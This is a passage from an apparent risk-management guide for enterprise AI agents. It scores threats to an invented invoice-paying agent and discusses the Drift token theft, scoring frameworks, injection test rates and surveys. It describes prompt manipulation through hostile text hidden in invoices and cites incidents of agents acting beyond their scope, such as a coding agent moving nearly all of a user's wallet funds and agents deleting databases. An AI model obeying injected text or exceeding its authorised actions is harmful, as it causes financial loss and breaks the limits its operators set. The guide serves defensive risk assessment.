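| Data exposure | The attacker copies customers' account records. | Data protection officer | £240,000 for the investigation, legal advice and letters to customers |

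If each of the three owners enters the full £280,000 cost of the incident, the register shows £840,000. At a 5% chance a year, the expected annual loss is £14,000, but the three rows would add up to £42,000. The organisation might then buy too much insurance or neglect another risk where the money would be better spent.

Counting each cost once corrects the total, but it could put the £10,000 vendor row at the bottom of the list, even though a proper review of the component might have prevented the whole incident. Each row therefore needs both the loss counted there, which staff use for totals, and the loss from the whole incident, which they use for ranking. A response that reduces the risk in all three rows, such as a fresh permission check costing £20,000, should also be counted once, because the organisation pays for it only once.

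Merging the rows would not work well, because each also covers other events. A vendor can go bankrupt without leaking anything, and a lost laptop can expose customer records. But the owners should remember that these three losses would occur together. Quinn and colleagues cite the US government's view of enterprise risks as "an interrelated portfolio" and find that enterprises often combine cybersecurity risks in an ad hoc way. If the incident happens, a shared incident number in the three rows lets finance add up the actual cost without double counting.

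### What agents add to data risk

An agent brings together information that a company used to keep apart. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that agent systems hold users' requests, the organisation's documents and the secret keys for connected services, which makes them attractive to attackers. Before the company installed the invoice agent, an attacker who wanted suppliers' letters, purchase orders and bank details had to break into three systems, but now the attacker can try to get them all from the server where the agent runs.

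Agents also make copies of the data they handle. If Harlow Print sends an invoice with its bank details on it, those details are soon in the inbox, the harness's text version of the invoice, the agent's notes on the supplier, the log of tool calls and the backups of all of these. They may also be on the model provider's servers because, as OpenAI notes, a harness on the company's own machine may still send documents and tool results to a remote model. If Harlow Print later asks the company to delete an old account number, staff will probably correct the supplier record and miss the other copies.

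Advice on logs differs. The agencies want comprehensive records of prompts, memory, internal reasoning and actions, because investigators otherwise struggle to explain what an agent did. OpenAI warns that prompts and context can create privacy obligations, and it prefers to log references and decisions with as little content as possible. A year of full-text logs would amount to a second copy of the company's most sensitive documents, so the log should normally hold, for example, an invoice's reference number and leave the invoice in one well-protected place. If the text exists nowhere else, as with a web page that may change, the harness can save it with a deletion date.

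A company can't take back a price once a competitor has seen it, though it can sometimes recover a payment. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply. The approval controls what the agent sends, but by then the agent may already have read a sensitive record, and the data could still leave by another permitted route. Limiting what the agent can read is therefore safer, as EchoLeak also showed. In the data exposure row, the assessor should separate passwords and keys, which the company can replace after a leak, from names, prices and letters, which it can't.

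### What agents add to vendor risk

Companies tend to review a vendor before they buy and perhaps once a year afterwards, but an agent's external components can change every week. A provider may replace the model, or a connector may gain a new action. The agencies also warn that some tools and agents load new software packages as they run, so staff may not have reviewed the code in use. OpenAI has a similar concern about skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent how to do a job. It prefers skills that the organisation owns to unvetted downloads.

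The agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions. A tool fixed at one version can't suddenly gain a new action, but it also doesn't receive security fixes, and the agencies want outside components kept up to date. One compromise is to hold each new version for a few days and test it on past invoices, with a faster route for urgent fixes. This is harder with a model that runs on the provider's servers, because the provider may retire the old version on its own schedule.

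Attackers also publish false tools under familiar names, and criminals already use a similar trick with ordinary business software. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes callers who pose as IT support and persuade staff to connect a malicious app to Salesforce, a system for customer records. The app is often an altered copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for moving data in bulk. Once an employee has authorised the app, a password reset doesn't remove it, and its activity can look like a trusted connection's.

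An agent that chooses its own tools could make the same mistake without a phone call, so the company's registry of trusted agents should also cover tools and their publishers.

The company's list of vendors may also be incomplete. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that an attack on Vercel, a hosting company, began with the compromise of Context.ai, an AI tool one employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal systems. A tool like this may not appear in purchasing records, so IT staff should also check which outside apps have access to employees' accounts.

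### The theft of Drift's access tokens

In August 2025 an attacker stole data from many companies through Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft that customers put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, and it held an OAuth token for each connection, though most of the affected companies probably regarded it as a chat window.

Several of the organisations involved published their own accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the findings of Google's investigators. The vendor, Clari/Salesloft, posted notices in its *Trust Center*. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that was one of the victims, also describes the theft.

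| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded material from it. |
| By 8 August | The attacker entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens for the connection. |
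| 23 August | The two companies notified Cloudflare. |
| 28 August | Google's investigators confirmed that the theft went beyond Salesforce. |
| 5 to 16 September | Salesloft took Drift offline to secure it. |

The attacker took records of customers, users, sales and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the attacker mainly wanted these credentials. The attacker also opened email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that their owners had connected to Drift.

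The attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Some customers had pasted keys into their messages. Cloudflare found and replaced 104 of its own API tokens but saw no suspicious use of them. On 9 August, three days before first entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker had tried a Cloudflare token that may have come from another victim's data. The token was invalid, but a working token exposed at one company could let an attacker break into another and expose its data too. Such a break-in would be a new incident with its own loss, and the register should link it to the first.

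The number of victims is uncertain. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Austin Larsen of Google puts it at over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce refers to a "small number of customers". Both can be true, since Salesforce has many customers and some of the 700 may have lost nothing. Cloudflare also writes of hundreds, and a register entry should be about that precise.

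For a Drift customer, the incident belongs in three rows of the risk register. Salesloft's loss of the tokens is a vendor risk, the attacker's use of them to pass as Drift is agent spoofing, and the stolen support cases are data exposure. It doesn't belong under prompt manipulation, because nobody had to trick the chatbot. Any product that stored the same tokens would have exposed the same data, with or without an AI model. The case is therefore good evidence of what can happen when one vendor holds tokens for hundreds of customers, but not of how agents behave.

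Customers could have limited the damage by accepting Drift's token only from the published list of IP addresses that its genuine traffic came from. This would have stopped an attacker connecting from elsewhere, though not one working from Drift's own servers. A token with fewer permissions would have helped in both cases. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, which does not seem to require permission to export every support case.

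In June 2026, a similar attack hit Klue, which sells a product for tracking competitors. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connects Klue to other software, and the code collected customers' OAuth tokens. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists nine connected products, including Salesforce, Google Drive and Slack. An assessor who treated the Drift incident as a one-off would have set the likelihood of such an attack too low.

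### Who is responsible for what

OpenAI distinguishes agents that an enterprise runs on its own infrastructure from those that a provider runs on a platform. The table applies this distinction to the main duties.

| Duty | The enterprise runs the agent | A provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the harness and the servers it runs on | Enterprise | Provider |
| Secure the model service | Provider | Provider |
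| Protect stored credentials | Enterprise | Provider, for those it holds |
| Limit what each credential allows | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Decide who may use the agent and which data it may reach | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Decide which actions need approval | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Collect logs | Enterprise, except inside the model service | Both; the enterprise has to find out what the provider can supply |

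A company that moves to a provider's platform hands over much of the technical work but still has to make the decisions about access and approval. Arrangements where the provider and the company each run part of the system need particular care. If a provider runs the invoice agent but the company runs the connector to its payment system, the company is still responsible for the connector, even when the provider's agent starts the request.

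OpenAI sells both models and agent platforms, so it has an interest in where this line falls. But Cloudflare, the customer in the Drift case, also accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and apologised to its own customers. A company may be entitled to compensation under its contract with a vendor, but that won't satisfy a supplier whose bank details have leaked.

The division of responsibility between vendor and customer matters most in an emergency. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but it told customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys to cancel those keys themselves, inside each service. Customers without a list of their connections would have had to make one first.

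### What to ask a vendor for

A company has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. The terms below cover the evidence the company should see before signing and the duties that continue afterwards.

| Term | What it should cover | How the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | Models, tools, connectors and software packages, with versions, and other firms that handle the data | Compare it with the tools the agent can actually call |
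| Security evidence | The vendor's threat model and recent audits | Confirm that they include the agent and its connections |
| Notice of changes | New models, actions, data destinations and subcontractors, before they take effect | Compare the list of actions each month |
| Logs | The agent, the user, the action, the destination and the result, in a form the company can export | Trace one payment from request to result |
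| Revocation | A time limit for stopping the agent and cancelling its access, including tokens already passed to other services | Cancel a test credential and try to use it |
| Incident notice | A deadline that runs from the first credible suspicion | Run a joint exercise with the vendor |
| Data handling | Where copies are, how long the vendor keeps them and how it deletes them | Ask for proof that a test record has gone |

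Both the agencies and OpenAI recommend keeping this inventory, often called a software bill of materials. When researchers find a flaw in a package, the company can use the inventory to see which of its agents contain that package. The inventory would have done little for Drift's customers, because the attacker stole tokens, which it doesn't list. An annual audit might not have caught the attacker in time either, because the months they spent in Salesloft's GitHub account could have fallen entirely between two audits.

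A vendor's notice of changes should cover changes to its own suppliers. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft added three subprocessors (outside firms that handle customers' data on its behalf), including one that supplies a chatbot. A customer that reviewed the list in January would have had an outdated copy within weeks.

Early notice of an incident helps mainly with the clean-up. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare three days after cancelling the tokens. If they had faced a 24-hour notice deadline, Cloudflare could have started replacing the keys in its support cases about two days sooner, but the attacker had already finished on 17 August. The first notice may also be too narrow. Salesloft initially said the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, and a company that relied on this would have left its other tokens in place. It is safer to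 cancel every credential the vendor holds and restore them one at a time.

The company should collect logs from both the vendor and the connected system. The attacker deleted the export job in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Cloudflare acknowledges that records of traffic between two outside services can be hard to capture.

A small company often can't change a large provider's standard contract. It can still issue tokens that have fewer permissions and expire sooner, restrict the IP addresses they work from, or keep its most sensitive records away from the agent.

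### The register rows

Suppose the company buys an outside service that reads scanned invoices for the invoice agent and opens the inbox with a token in the agent's name. A thief could steal the token from the vendor, then use it to impersonate the agent and read the inbox. The register needs a vendor row for the theft and a data exposure row for the contents of the inbox. The existing row for impersonation of the invoice agent can cover the use of the stolen token, once its description includes credentials that vendors hold.

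| Field | Breach at the invoice-reading service | Exposure of suppliers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An attacker breaks into the service and steals its token for the invoice inbox. The company has no other way to read scanned invoices, so staff have to process them by hand. | The invoice inbox holds years of suppliers' bank details and prices, and the token opens all of it. An attacker with the token copies the contents, and the company has to investigate and warn its suppliers. |
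| Category | Vendor risk | Data exposure |
| Likelihood, impact and exposure | Awaiting assessment | Awaiting assessment |
| Loss counted in this row | Manual processing and a replacement service | Investigation, legal advice and letters to suppliers |
| Linked rows | Exposure of suppliers' data; impersonation of the invoice agent | Breach at the invoice-reading service; impersonation of the invoice agent |
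| Response type | Mitigate | Mitigate |
| Response description | Agree terms for changes, logs, incident notice and revocation; test revocation twice a year; keep a second way to read scans | Accept the token only from the service's addresses; limit it to new invoices; move older ones to a separate archive; keep references instead of full text in logs |
| Residual risk | The service may fail in a way that the contract doesn't cover. | An attacker on the service's own servers can still read new invoices, and the company can't take back what it has lost. |
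| Owner | Head of procurement | Data protection officer |
| Status | Open | Open |
| Agent identifier | FIN-AGENT-01 | FIN-AGENT-01 |

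## How can the likelihood and impact of each threat be estimated?

The likelihood, impact and exposure fields still read "Awaiting assessment" in every row for the invoice agent. To fill them in, the owners have to estimate how often each event will happen and what it will cost. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fire from decades of claims, but most companies have used agents for only a year or two, and developers replace the models every few months.

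Several published methods turn an assessor's judgement into a score. They take less time than calculating risk in monetary terms. An assessor can also use them without data, which is both an advantage and their main weakness.

### Five-point scales and relevance thresholds

Under GovTech's ARC framework, the assessor rates each risk's impact from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic) and its likelihood from 1 (very rare) to 5 (very likely). Khoo and colleagues suggest judging impact by the field of work, the agent's purpose, the sensitivity of its data and the importance of the system. Likelihood depends on how easily a known failure could happen again and how much access an attacker would need.

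The organisation then sets a minimum, called a relevance threshold, for each rating. Only risks that reach both thresholds need specific controls. Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two invented systems. Researcher searches the web and compiles reports, and Vibe Coder builds simple web applications from a description and puts them on a test server.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
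| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Impact threshold | 3 | 3 |
| Likelihood threshold | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 (26%) | 25 (52%) |
| Example | A malicious website manipulates the agent: impact 4, likelihood 5 | The agent deletes database tables: impact 3, likelihood 4 |

The manipulation gets a likelihood of 5 because attackers have already done it in real cases without access to the system. The deletion gets an impact of only 3 because nobody uses the applications on the test server for real work. The same deletion in a live finance system should get a higher impact rating.

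Researcher's ten relevant risks lead to 17 controls. Vibe Coder has more relevant risks partly because it can do more and partly because its company chose a lower likelihood threshold. Both factors differ between the two cases, so the example doesn't show how much each contributes.

Moving a threshold by one point can halve the list of risks or leave it unchanged, depending on where the ratings cluster. The appendix gives 28 ratings for Researcher, and nine reach both thresholds. Raising the likelihood threshold from 4 to 5 would leave four of them, and lowering it to 3 would add none. Readers can't reproduce the count of ten exactly, because the list in the text includes two risks that the appendix marks as not relevant and two risk numbers that don't appear in the 46-entry register.

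A rule that requires minimum scores for both impact and likelihood also removes rare but disastrous risks. If both minimums are 3, the rule removes a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 but keeps one that scores 3 on both. A company can correct this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has not yet been evaluated empirically.

### Tiers for a whole agent

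Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate the agent as a whole. Their method shares its initials with GovTech's but works differently. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, among them autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data, and then applies these rules:

- The agent is high risk if any dimension scores 3, or if it runs with full autonomy while a person can only watch.
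- It is medium risk if its highest score is 2, or if its average is at least 1.5.
- It is low risk if every dimension scores 1.

The average never determines the tier, because an agent with an average of 1.5 must have at least one score of 2 or 3, which already makes it medium or high risk. Liu and colleagues intend the highest score to determine the tier because they believe no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. In one of their examples, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is high risk because it handles regulated data.

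Hardly any agent is low risk under these rules. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score as illustrations, four are high risk and three are medium. Even an assistant that answers common questions is medium risk, because it remembers the conversation and may read internal documents.

The invoice agent's risk tier is open to disagreement. Under the rubric, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores 3. The invoice agent has that authority up to £50,000, so it is high risk. But the illustrative profile for transaction agents scores them 1 on the same dimension and puts them in the medium tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and they report no validation study.

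Assigning one tier to the whole agent doesn't rank the five threats, because all five get the same tier. Tiers are more useful to a company with 40 agents that has to decide which to assess first.

### A score for each vulnerability

OWASP has a system for scoring security flaws in agents, AIVSS, and released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It starts with the flaw's 0 to 10 score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard rating for software flaws. It then adds points for the agent's abilities, because the same database flaw does more damage in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

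The calculation has two steps:

U = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

S = (B + U) × M

B is the flaw's CVSS score, U is the amount added for the agent, and S is the final score. F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if an exploit is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

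Suppose a flaw in the invoice agent's harness lets hidden text through, and the flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0 and a working demonstration. The agent might score 1 each for autonomy, control through ordinary language and long-term memory. It might score 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its unpredictability and the gaps in its logs, and 0 each for changes of identity, work with other agents and self-modification. F is therefore 5, and U is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 1.94. The final score is 7.9 (high) with no mitigation and 5.3 (medium) with strong mitigation.

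Strong mitigation cannot reduce the score by more than a third, even if a payment check stops nine in ten frauds. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. The score of 5.3 is also below the flaw's original CVSS score of 6.0, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as the baseline floor.

OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank threats but don't measure how far apart they are. It advises users not to average the scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are critical. The same problem affects the formula itself, which adds and multiplies ordinal ratings, so the decimal places in its scores don't reflect any measurement.

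Ghosh and colleagues consider CVSS suitable for ordinary security flaws but insufficient for harm that spreads through an agent system. AIVSS partly fixes this, but its scoring still starts from a flaw, and there is none when the agent splits the invoice into three payments.

| Method | What it rates | What decides the result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovTech's ARC | Each risk | Two ratings and the company's thresholds | Two invented systems |
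| TrustX | The whole agent | The highest of twelve scores, or full autonomy | Illustrative profiles of seven types of agent |
| AIVSS | A technical flaw | The CVSS score, ten factors, known attacks and mitigation | Scored examples; calibration in real use still to come |

### How much harm the agent could do

OpenAI offers three measures of impact that don't involve a score.

| Measure | Meaning | The invoice agent |
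|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | What the agent can read or use, what it can do there, and where it can send data or money | Years of suppliers' emails and invoices, all purchase orders, 3,000 supplier records, any email address and any bank account |
| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible once the enforced controls are taken into account | Payments of up to £50,000 to the wrong account, corrupted records, and leaked prices or bank details |
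| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome before someone else has to make a decision | The loss of everything in the payment account, up to £50,000 at a time |

Only enforced controls reduce the blast radius. For example, it shrinks if the supplier database refuses changes to bank details, but not if the agent is only instructed to question unusual invoices.

The maximum completed effect is the easiest of the three to express in money. Suppose an agent normally pays out £400,000 a day, the company sets a daily limit of £500,000 in the payment system, and finance reviews the payments every morning. These controls reduce that maximum from the whole account balance to £500,000. If nobody reviews the payments between Friday morning and Monday morning, and payments continue over the weekend, the maximum is £1.5 million.

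A payment limit does nothing about disclosure, so OpenAI also wants assessors to identify outcomes that are irreversible, regulated or hard to detect.

These measures describe the worst case but not its likelihood. The impact field should hold the cost of a typical event, and the linked record should hold the maximum completed effect, so a manager can see both.

### A worked estimate in money

An assessor can break the likelihood of prompt manipulation into steps and estimate each one. The figures here are invented. Suppose the company now receives 40,000 invoices a year, nearly twice the 400 a week in the earlier examples. One invoice in 2,000 contains hostile text, and 2% of those invoices deceive the agent. A check on payments to new accounts stops 90% of the resulting frauds, and each one that gets through costs £40,000.

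| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile invoices a year | 40,000 ÷ 2,000 | 20 |
| Hostile invoices that deceive the agent | 20 × 2% | 0.4 |
| Frauds that get past the payment check | 0.4 × 10% | 0.04 |
| Average yearly loss | 0.04 × £40,000 | £1,600 |

With the check, the company would lose money about once in 25 years, rather than once every two and a half years. Losses without the check would average £16,000 a year, so the check saves £14,400 a year on this threat. It may save more by stopping ordinary invoice fraud.

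The inputs vary in reliability. Finance can count the invoices, and testers can estimate how often the agent fails. Managers can add faulty requests to the approval queue and measure how many the check catches. The share of hostile invoices is the least reliable input, because the company knows only about those that its filters or staff recognised. That share could also rise quickly if fraudsters learn that the company uses an agent.

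Success rates in published injection tests range from under 1% to over 95%, so the loss estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of 2%. At 30%, the average loss would be £24,000 a year even with the check. If the share of hostile invoices, the agent's failure rate and the check's failure rate could each be three times too high or too low, the average could be anywhere from about £60 to about £43,000 a year. The register should give a range like this along with the central figure.

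### When the average misleads

In about 96 years out of 100 the company will lose nothing to this threat, and in most of the others it will lose £40,000. It will never lose the average of £1,600 in a single year. That matters little if the company can absorb £40,000, but a much larger, rarer loss can have the same average.

The calculation treats the 20 hostile invoices as independent attacks, but one fraudster could send them all with the same hidden text. If the agent and the check respond the same way every time, either all 20 attacks fail or all 20 succeed.

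A single successful fraud can also lead to repeated payments. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details, every later payment to that supplier goes to the fraudster until someone notices.

| Pattern | Chance of a loss in a year | Loss when it happens | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate attacks, one payment each | 3.9% | Usually £40,000 | £1,600 |
| 20 identical attacks that succeed or fail together | 0.2% | £800,000 | £1,600 |
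| 20 separate attacks, five payments each before anyone notices | 3.9% | Usually £200,000 | £8,000 |

The first two patterns have the same average, but an £800,000 loss could put a small company out of business. A daily limit or an alert about repeated wording helps with the campaign of identical invoices. For the repeated payments, speed matters most, because the company can stop the other four if the supplier complains after the first missing payment.

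### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers send the agent 300 hostile invoices and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n trials without a success, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3 ÷ n, so they would need about 3,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

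Even if none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. In the worked estimate, a 1% rate would mean an average loss of £800 a year with the payment check in place and £8,000 without it. If six of the 300 attacks had succeeded, the best estimate would be the 2% used in the example, but the true rate could plausibly lie between about 0.7% and 4.3%.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the attacks the company will face. Running ten hostile texts thirty times each gives 300 trials, but they mainly show how the agent handles those ten texts.

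An attacker who adapts violates the second condition. In the browser tests described earlier, revising the attacks raised their success rate against one model from under 1% to 65%, and no number of trials with fixed attacks can rule out such an increase. The company also needs testers who revise their attacks, and it should report their results as the share of scenarios they broke within a stated number of attempts.

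Some published rates are even less closely related to the chance of an incident. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) tested a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser with four models each. It reports an average "governance risk" of 56.25% and a privacy risk of 65% for the stock adviser, which uses several agents. These scores are based on the share of criteria that each response violated, with extra weight for violations that people confirmed. The researchers also replaced scenarios that provoked nothing worrying from a baseline agent, which makes sense for finding weaknesses but raises the scores. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells security for AI systems.

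Even a large number of runs can't make up for testing an agent unlike the company's own. Ghosh and colleagues published records of 10,796 runs, roughly half of them with defences. All the runs used one AI research assistant, so they show fairly precisely how well that assistant's defences work but very little about an agent that pays invoices. The company could still copy the study's design and run the same attacks on its own agent with each control switched on and off.

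### Surveys and collections of incidents

The 2026 EMA survey is the most prominent evidence on how often agents go wrong. According to TechInformed, its headline figure of 65% combines the 29% of organisations that had a measurable impact from an agent acting outside its scope or access with the 36% that had a near miss they caught in time. EMA doesn't break down the impacts by type or severity, so the 29% could include both small overspends and serious data leaks.

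EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. About 91% worked in technology functions, so the survey included few of the finance managers who would deal with a wrong payment. About 71% worked for organisations headquartered in North America. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that the sample included organisations that were still evaluating agents.

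Cequence paid for the research and sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from a high figure. But the true figure could also be higher than 65%, because some organisations would not know about an incident. Mascellino reports that 46% of respondents could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days.

*Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey commissioned by Zenity, another agent security company. Only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 53% said that this happens occasionally or sometimes. In the EMA survey, just over a third of organisations knew of no out-of-scope action. The difference in wording probably explains part of the gap, since a person can believe that agents sometimes exceed their permissions without knowing of a particular case.

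Neither survey gives a likelihood for a single agent. If every organisation ran one agent, 65% would mean that most agents go out of scope. If every organisation ran 50, a chance of about 2% per agent would produce the same 65%. To estimate the likelihood for a single agent, an assessor would need to know how many agents each organisation ran and for how long.

Collections of incidents give more detail about each case. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 for the data security company Cyera. They sorted the records with a Claude model and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 relevant cases and counted 188 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

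The totals may be unreliable. Halamish and Tokarev also describe the 188 as cases that involved companies' production environments, which is a different definition. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 and match neither total. One of their examples, the exposure of customer records from a Sears chatbot, seems to have resulted from a database left open to the public, which can happen without any action by an agent.

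The collection can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. It shows only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which Halamish and Tokarev link to the spread of coding agents. Incidents could rise with the number of agents even if each agent became safer. Halamish and Tokarev also expect that many leaks and access problems never become public. Cyera, like the sponsors of the two surveys, sells products for this problem.

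The cases are more useful for the impact field. Three companies or developers received bills of $47,000 after agents got stuck in loops, which gives an assessor a realistic figure for a runaway workflow. In a clear example of unauthorised task execution, a user asked a coding agent to close one cryptocurrency position, and it moved about $1,446, nearly all the money in the user's main wallet, to another wallet. But 65 of the 137 cases of damage were deletions, mostly by coding agents, and the invoice agent has no tool for deleting a database. The 188 cases also exclude outside attackers, so they provide no evidence about injected instructions or stolen credentials.

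The company's own logs are a better source for events that happen several times a year. For rarer events, the assessor has to combine tests, other companies' incidents and judgement, and should record which of these the estimate relies on.

### The case against risk matrices

Many companies show their scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. One manager may take a word such as "likely" to mean once a month, and another once in ten years. The scales below avoid this by giving every score a range.

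| Score | Likelihood (events a year) | Impact (loss per event) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 0.01 | Below £1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.1 | £1,000 to £10,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 1 | £10,000 to £100,000 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | £100,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | More than 10 | Above £1 million |

Critics object that a matrix can still rank risks wrongly. Suppose one event happens every 8 years and costs £12,000, and another happens every 12 years and costs £900,000. The first scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and the second scores 2 and 4. A company that multiplies the scores gets 9 for the first and 8 for the second, so it deals with the first sooner. Yet the first costs an average of £1,500 a year and the second £75,000, which is 50 times as much.

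Defenders of matrices reply that a calculation in money is no better when its inputs are guesses. The £1,600 figure looks precise, but it could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Staff from finance, IT and procurement can agree on a matrix score in a few minutes, and its broad ranges show how little they know. They can then spend their time estimating in money the few risks where the answer would change a decision.

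This reply justifies broad ranges but not multiplying the scores. Each range on these scales is ten times the one below, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying amounts. The two events above then tie at 6, which still hides the difference between them, and an event that scores one point higher than another can even have the smaller average loss. An event that scores at least two points higher always has the larger average loss, unless either event has an open-ended score of 1 or 5 on one of the scales.

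OWASP is also developing decision trees to use with its scores. After scoring a flaw, an assessor answers a series of questions that lead to an action, such as repairing the flaw immediately. The answers can reflect the organisation's own situation, but someone still has to choose the questions and decide where each answer leads.

### Scores for the invoice agent

The table has one row for each threat, scored before any proposed response takes effect. The table's evidence is invented. The row for unauthorised task execution uses the merged supplier records, and the head of procurement would score the unplanned renewal separately.

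| Threat | Basis for the estimate | Average yearly loss | Likelihood + impact | A bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised task execution | One harmful merger in three months of logs | 4 × £3,000 = £12,000 | 4 + 2 = 6 | £50,000 that the wrong supplier refuses to return |
| Prompt manipulation | The worked estimate without the payment check | 0.4 × £40,000 = £16,000 | 3 + 3 = 6 | £800,000 from 20 identical invoices |
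| Agent spoofing | Judgement: one stolen credential in 20 years | 0.05 × £400,000 = £20,000 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Everything in the payment account |
| Privilege escalation | Two edits in three months for staff without the right to make them | 8 × £250 = £2,000 | 4 + 1 = 5 | £100,000 if a dishonest clerk redirects payments |
| Unintended workflow chaining | Two split invoices in three months; one in four such invoices is for faulty goods | 2 × £12,000 = £24,000 | 4 + 3 = 7 | £120,000 for goods that never arrive |

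Workflow chaining scores highest, but by only one point, and its average loss is too close to those of the three threats that score 6 to rank the four with confidence. Their bad-case losses differ more clearly. With ARC thresholds of 3 for both likelihood and impact, only prompt manipulation and workflow chaining would count as relevant. Agent spoofing would be excluded because its likelihood is 2, even though it has the second-highest average loss and could empty the account.

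The logs cover only three months, which is too short for a firm estimate. One harmful merger in that time is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every ten years to about 22 a year. The head of accounts payable should enter this range as well as the score, and repeat the search when a full year of logs is available.

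## How is each risk treated, and how is its entry kept current?

The head of accounts payable now has an estimate that prompt manipulation will cost £16,000 a year if the company takes no further action. The next steps are to choose a response, decide whether the company can accept the remaining risk, and keep checking that the entry still describes the agent in use.

### Four responses

| Response | Example with the invoice agent | What can still go wrong |
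|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The company takes away the agent's power to change bank details, and clerks make the changes. | A fraudster can deceive a clerk. |
| Reduce (mitigate) | The payment system requires approval based on an invoice's full value. | A reviewer may approve a bad invoice. |
| Transfer | Under its contract, the invoice-reading service pays for letters to suppliers after a breach. | Suppliers may stop trusting the company. |
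| Accept | The agent sometimes sends a supplier an unnecessary query. Staff count the complaints and do nothing else. | Each query wastes a few minutes. |

The right response type depends on how broadly the row describes the risk. Removing the agent's permission to change bank details avoids the risk that the agent will change them, but only reduces the wider risk of invoice fraud, because the fraudster can write to a clerk instead. To avoid all invoice fraud through the agent, the company would have to stop using it for invoices, and clerks would have to process all 40,000 a year.

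### How much autonomy to allow

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want companies to prioritize reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards and test methods mature.

OpenAI suggests giving an agent a narrow purpose at first and widening its capabilities as evidence builds that its limits work. Before each expansion, security staff should understand what extra authority the agent will get, confirm that someone has approved it, and check that monitoring and recovery would still be adequate.

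The two positions overlap, because the agencies also recommend increasing autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. But under the agencies' current advice, good results don't qualify an agent for a high-risk task, whereas OpenAI sets no such limit. OpenAI gains from wider use of agents, while the agencies are responsible for security and gain little from a company's savings.

A company could use stages like these for the invoice agent.

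| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments for a clerk to schedule | 1,000 drafts without a serious error |
| 2 | Pay established suppliers up to £1,000 | Three months within all limits, and a successful drill in stopping the agent |
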